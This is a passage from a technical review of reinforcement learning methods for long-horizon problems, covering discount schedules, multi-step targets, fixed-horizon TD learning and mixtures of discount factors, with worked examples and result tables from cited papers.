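Here t_avg is the averaging time of the best policy. It is the smallest number such that, from any history, the policy's average reward over T steps is within t_avg/T of its long-run average. If one possible history ends in permanent ruin, no finite t_avg exists, so the bound gives no guarantee.

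The drawback is slow progress. The leading term of the average loss per step falls as T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many steps. The horizon also grows slowly. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the horizon reaches 10 steps after 100,000 steps and 100 after ten billion. The 20-step walk with rewards of 0.1 and 1 needs a horizon of 9.2, which the agent would reach after about 66,000 steps. With rewards of 0.9 and 1, the walk needs a horizon of 190, which would take about 250 billion steps.

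In the paper's example, a service station earns $1 per customer and can serve slowly for free or quickly for $0.50 per step. Slow service damages its reputation, so fewer customers arrive later. The agent's table records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation. Two simpler agents started with slow service, looked for a better option, and never switched. In results averaged over 200 simulations, the optimistic agent eventually learned that fast service is more profitable.

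Jin, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, also raise γ over time. They chose this route partly because nobody had shown how many samples differential Q-learning needs. Their table holds values multiplied by 1 − γ, so that the entries stay on the scale of a single reward:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ (1 − γ) r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

Both α and γ follow fixed schedules. The designer doesn't need to know the mixing time t_mix or the length of training, and can stop training at any point. The method needs on the order of |S||A| t_mix⁸/η⁸ samples to find a policy whose average reward is within η of the best. Estimating only the best average reward takes on the order of |S||A| t_mix⁵/η⁵ samples.

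With t_mix = 10 and η = 0.1, the first bound is 10¹⁶ samples per state-action pair if its constant is 1. The known lower bound for methods that are given t_mix is about 1,000. According to the paper, the bounds leave enormous room for improvement. The method also requires a simulator that can sample every pair at every iteration, so it does not address exploration.

A rising schedule can also do worse than a constant γ. Albelaihi and Altahhan trained neural-network agents with γ rising linearly from 0.80 to 0.99. On Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, their total reward over training was −66,684, compared with −37,900 for agents with γ fixed at 0.99. On an easier pole-balancing task, the rising schedule did slightly better.

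Each increase in γ makes much of the old table wrong. If the average reward is 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises a typical value from 100 to 1,000. Naik and colleagues suggest that centering would help, because the agent could immediately compute the shared part of the values, R̄/(1 − γ), for the new γ. They leave combining centering with an increasing γ to future work.

### Passing reward back several steps at a time

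The methods so far change what the agent values or how it represents values. Multi-step methods only change how quickly a reward reaches earlier entries, so they address slow learning and leave the objective alone. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × (estimate for the state reached after n steps)

Eligibility traces mix targets of all lengths. Every pair has a trace e(s, a). After each step, the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the pair it has just used. It then updates the whole table:

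Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × gap × e(s, a), for every pair

Setting the trace-decay parameter λ to 0 gives the ordinary one-step update, while at λ = 1 a reward updates every earlier state-action pair in the episode, weakened only by discounting.

The earlier formula still applies to the chain of 20 transitions, but with fewer successes. A one-step learner needs 20 successes in independent trials that each succeed with probability α, and an n-step learner needs only 20/n, rounded up. With traces, the number of successes is random and averages 1 + 19(1 − λ), or 4.8 at λ = 0.8. The next table uses α = 0.1. Its last column gives the spread that reward noise causes in a single undiscounted target, where the noise in each reward has standard deviation σ.

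| Target | Trips until the first entry reaches half its true value | Spread of one target |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 197 | 1.0σ |
| Traces, λ = 0.8 | 44 | 1.7σ |
| 5 steps | 37 | 2.2σ |
| 10 steps | 17 | 3.2σ |
| 20 steps | 7 | 4.5σ |

With these methods, the learner's estimate also reflects late harm sooner. In the chain whose first transition has a reward of 1 and whose last has a reward of −10, the one-step learner at γ = 0.99 made about 150 passes before its estimate turned negative. The estimate turns negative after 17 passes with λ = 0.8 and after only one with 20-step targets.

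When the agent evaluates the policy it follows, all these targets have the same average once the table is correct. But Q-learning estimates a greedy policy while following an exploratory one, and longer targets include the results of the agent's random moves. In the warehouse with a 32-cell corridor, no discounting and ε = 0.1, one-step Q-learning learns the correct value of 10 for the far parcel. With 5-step targets the value settles at 2.6, because many trips end early when the cart stops at random. With targets that run to the end of the episode it settles at 1.94, the same as for SARSA. The cart then takes the near parcel, worth 2, so the longer targets have reintroduced the short-horizon bias they were meant to reduce.

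Watkins's remedy was to cut the trace whenever the agent explores. With two actions and ε = 0.1, this happens once in 20 steps on average, which limits how far back a reward can propagate in one episode. Another remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to runs that the greedy policy could have produced. A run of 20 greedy choices has a probability of 0.36, so it gets a weight of about 2.8, and all other runs get zero. The average is then correct, but even without random rewards, the standard deviation of a single target is 1.3 times the value.

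### A separate table for each number of steps

A designer who knows the target horizon can have the agent learn exactly that. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, keep one table for the reward over the next step, another for the next two steps, and so on up to a final horizon H. The table for m steps bootstraps from the one for m − 1:

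Qₘ(s, a) ← Qₘ(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Qₘ₋₁(s′, ·) − Qₘ(s, a) ]

Q₀ is always zero. The discount factor γ can be 1, so rewards within H steps can all count fully, which addresses the bias caused by discounting. In the 20-step walk, staying has the higher value in the 22-step table and walking has the higher value in the 23-step table, which is correct for both horizons.

De Asis and colleagues prove convergence for a fixed behaviour policy, under the usual conditions on learning rates and some technical assumptions. No table bootstraps from itself, so a table's errors can't feed back into it. This also shortens the delay in the rewarding loop. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the 100-step table comes within 1% of its true value after about 1,100 updates, compared with 4,600 for Q-learning at γ = 0.99. The delay is no shorter in the 20-transition chain, because the reward still moves back one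 transition per trip.

The method stores H tables and makes H updates per step. If the agent only evaluates a fixed policy, n-step targets let it skip most of the tables, which reduces the work per step from 100 operations to 19 for H = 100. If it must also improve its policy, it needs every table, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next.

An agent that always acts on the H-step table may also put off collecting a reward forever. If a reward of 10 stays available and nothing is discounted, collecting it now has the same H-step value as collecting it one step later, so the agent may keep waiting. If the deployment has a known end, the agent should instead use the table for the number of steps that remain.

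De Asis and colleagues tested the method in a maze where a random move replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time and every step gives a reward of −1. Over the first 100 episodes, H = 16 did considerably better than H = 32 or H = 48, and H = 8 did badly. The poor result at H = 8 makes sense because every action has the same 8-step return, −8, in any state more than eight steps from the goal.

The advantage of H = 16 may be limited to early training. Ferguson, in *Exploring One-Step Fixed Horizon Q Learning in Tabular Stochastic Environments*, repeated the experiment for 1,000 episodes. At α = 0.1, the mean lengths of the last 100 episodes were:

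| H | Steps per episode |
|---|---|
| 8 | 77.3 |
| 16 | 72.4 |
| 32 | 72.3 |
| 48 | 73.3 |

Only H = 8 differed significantly from the rest. However, Ferguson multiplied the learning rate by 0.999 after every step, so after 10,000 steps it had fallen to about one twenty-thousandth of its initial value. The tables had almost stopped changing early in the runs, which lasted more than 70,000 steps, so the experiment cannot show which horizon is best after full training. Both studies measured only episode length, and the maze has no error states.

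### Averaging over many discount factors

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained one set of values for each of several discount factors and combined them to imitate how people and animals discount, which fits a hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), better than γᵗ. Sozou had earlier explained how averaging produces this curve. If an agent faces a constant risk of ending at each moment, and its belief about the unknown rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its average chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

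A hyperbolic discount curve falls much more slowly than an exponential one over long delays. With k = 0.1, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.09 on the hyperbolic curve and 0.00005 on the exponential curve with the same initial slope. In the example with a gain of 1 now and a cost of 100 after 50 steps, the hyperbolic agent discounts the cost to 16.7 and declines, while the exponential agent discounts it to 0.67 and accepts.

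An agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its preferences as time passes. Suppose k = 1 and the agent can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that arrives ten steps later. It prefers the larger reward when the smaller one is more than 19 steps away, but prefers the smaller one when it is closer than that. The agent can therefore plan to wait for the larger reward but act short-sightedly when the smaller one is near. Fedus and colleagues also found that learning many discount factors at once often improved a strong Atari-playing agent, even when the agent didn't discount hyperbolically.

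Two methods from 2026 choose the mixture separately in each state. Samiei and colleagues train one table per discount factor with Expected SARSA and traces at λ = 0.8. A small network assigns weights to the tables, and training adjusts it to reduce the gap in the undiscounted update. The method requires one table and one set of traces per discount factor, plus the network.

The mixture of discount factors was tested on three grid tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes each and ten runs. The first was the foraging task with 40 rewards, where effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps had worked best. The second had a goal worth 40 and lava cells with a penalty of 0.1 each, and horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. The third had a prize worth 36 that disappeared after a time limit, plus smaller rewards worth 4 in total, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best. The mixture earned between 36 and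 40 throughout and always collected the prize. It collected the smaller rewards less reliably, and in five runs it gave more weight to discount factors that did worse on their own.

According to the accompanying theorem, the weights move to the best discount factor, but this assumes that the table for that factor has the smallest undiscounted error. A fully learned table with γ = 1 has zero undiscounted error. If γ = 1 is among the candidates, as it was in the paper's tests of single factors, the assumption can hold only when γ = 1 is also the best choice, which it was not in the foraging task. The experiments measured only reward, and the paper does not report how often agents entered the lava.

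Q(γ_H), by Albelaihi and Altahhan, keeps five tables with discount factors from 0.70 to 0.99 and updates each by ordinary Q-learning. To choose an action, the agent averages the highest and lowest of the five estimates for each action. It converts these averages into a confidence between 0, when all actions look equally good, and 1, when one is clearly best. As confidence rises, the agent shifts most of the weight from the tables with low γ to those with high γ. Each table has the usual convergence guarantee for its own discount factor if exploration is sufficient, but no theorem covers the mixture.

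The mixture can be short-sighted even when every table is correct. In the 20-step walk, walking has the higher value in the tables for 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. But the averaged estimates for the two actions are so close that confidence is only 0.10 with the paper's default settings. The tables for 0.70 and 0.80 therefore get 73% of the weight, and the agent stays. Multiplying every reward by ten raises confidence to 0.99, and the agent walks, although the problem is essentially the same. Albelaihi and Altahhan acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the scale of rewards. With the penalty of 100 after 50 steps, the agent chooses correctly under the same settings, because the penalty is large enough to bring confidence close to 1.

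Q(γ_H) did best on MountainCar and Acrobot, two tasks with delayed reward and continuous states, where it needed 6.0% and 2.1% fewer steps than the best alternative. It never came first on the tasks with a finite set of states. The results are average steps per episode over 200 episodes and ten runs. The other methods had an advantage because each used whichever discount factor turned out best for it.

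| Task | Q(γ_H) | Q-learning | SARSA | Expected SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 37.6 | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| Windy grid world | 162.9 | 160.5 | 162.7 | 163.1 |
| FrozenLake | 76.7 | 76.6 | 77.1 | 72.8 |
| Cliff walking | 58.3 | 55.2 | 57.0 | 59.4 |
| Slippery cliff walking | 61.9 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 61.9 |

Q(γ_H) therefore performs almost as well as a well-tuned agent without searching for γ, though it needs five tables instead of one. On the slippery cliff it clearly beat Q-learning over the whole run, but in the last 50 episodes it took 29.0 steps, slightly more than Q-learning or SARSA.

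The paper reports only episode length for the two cliff tasks, so it does not show which method was safer. In the usual version of FrozenLake, falling through the ice ends the episode, so a short episode may mean the agent fell. All five tables use Q-learning's update, so mixing horizons does not teach the agent to keep away from the edge while it explores. Albelaihi and Altahhan note that SARSA keeps its advantage there.
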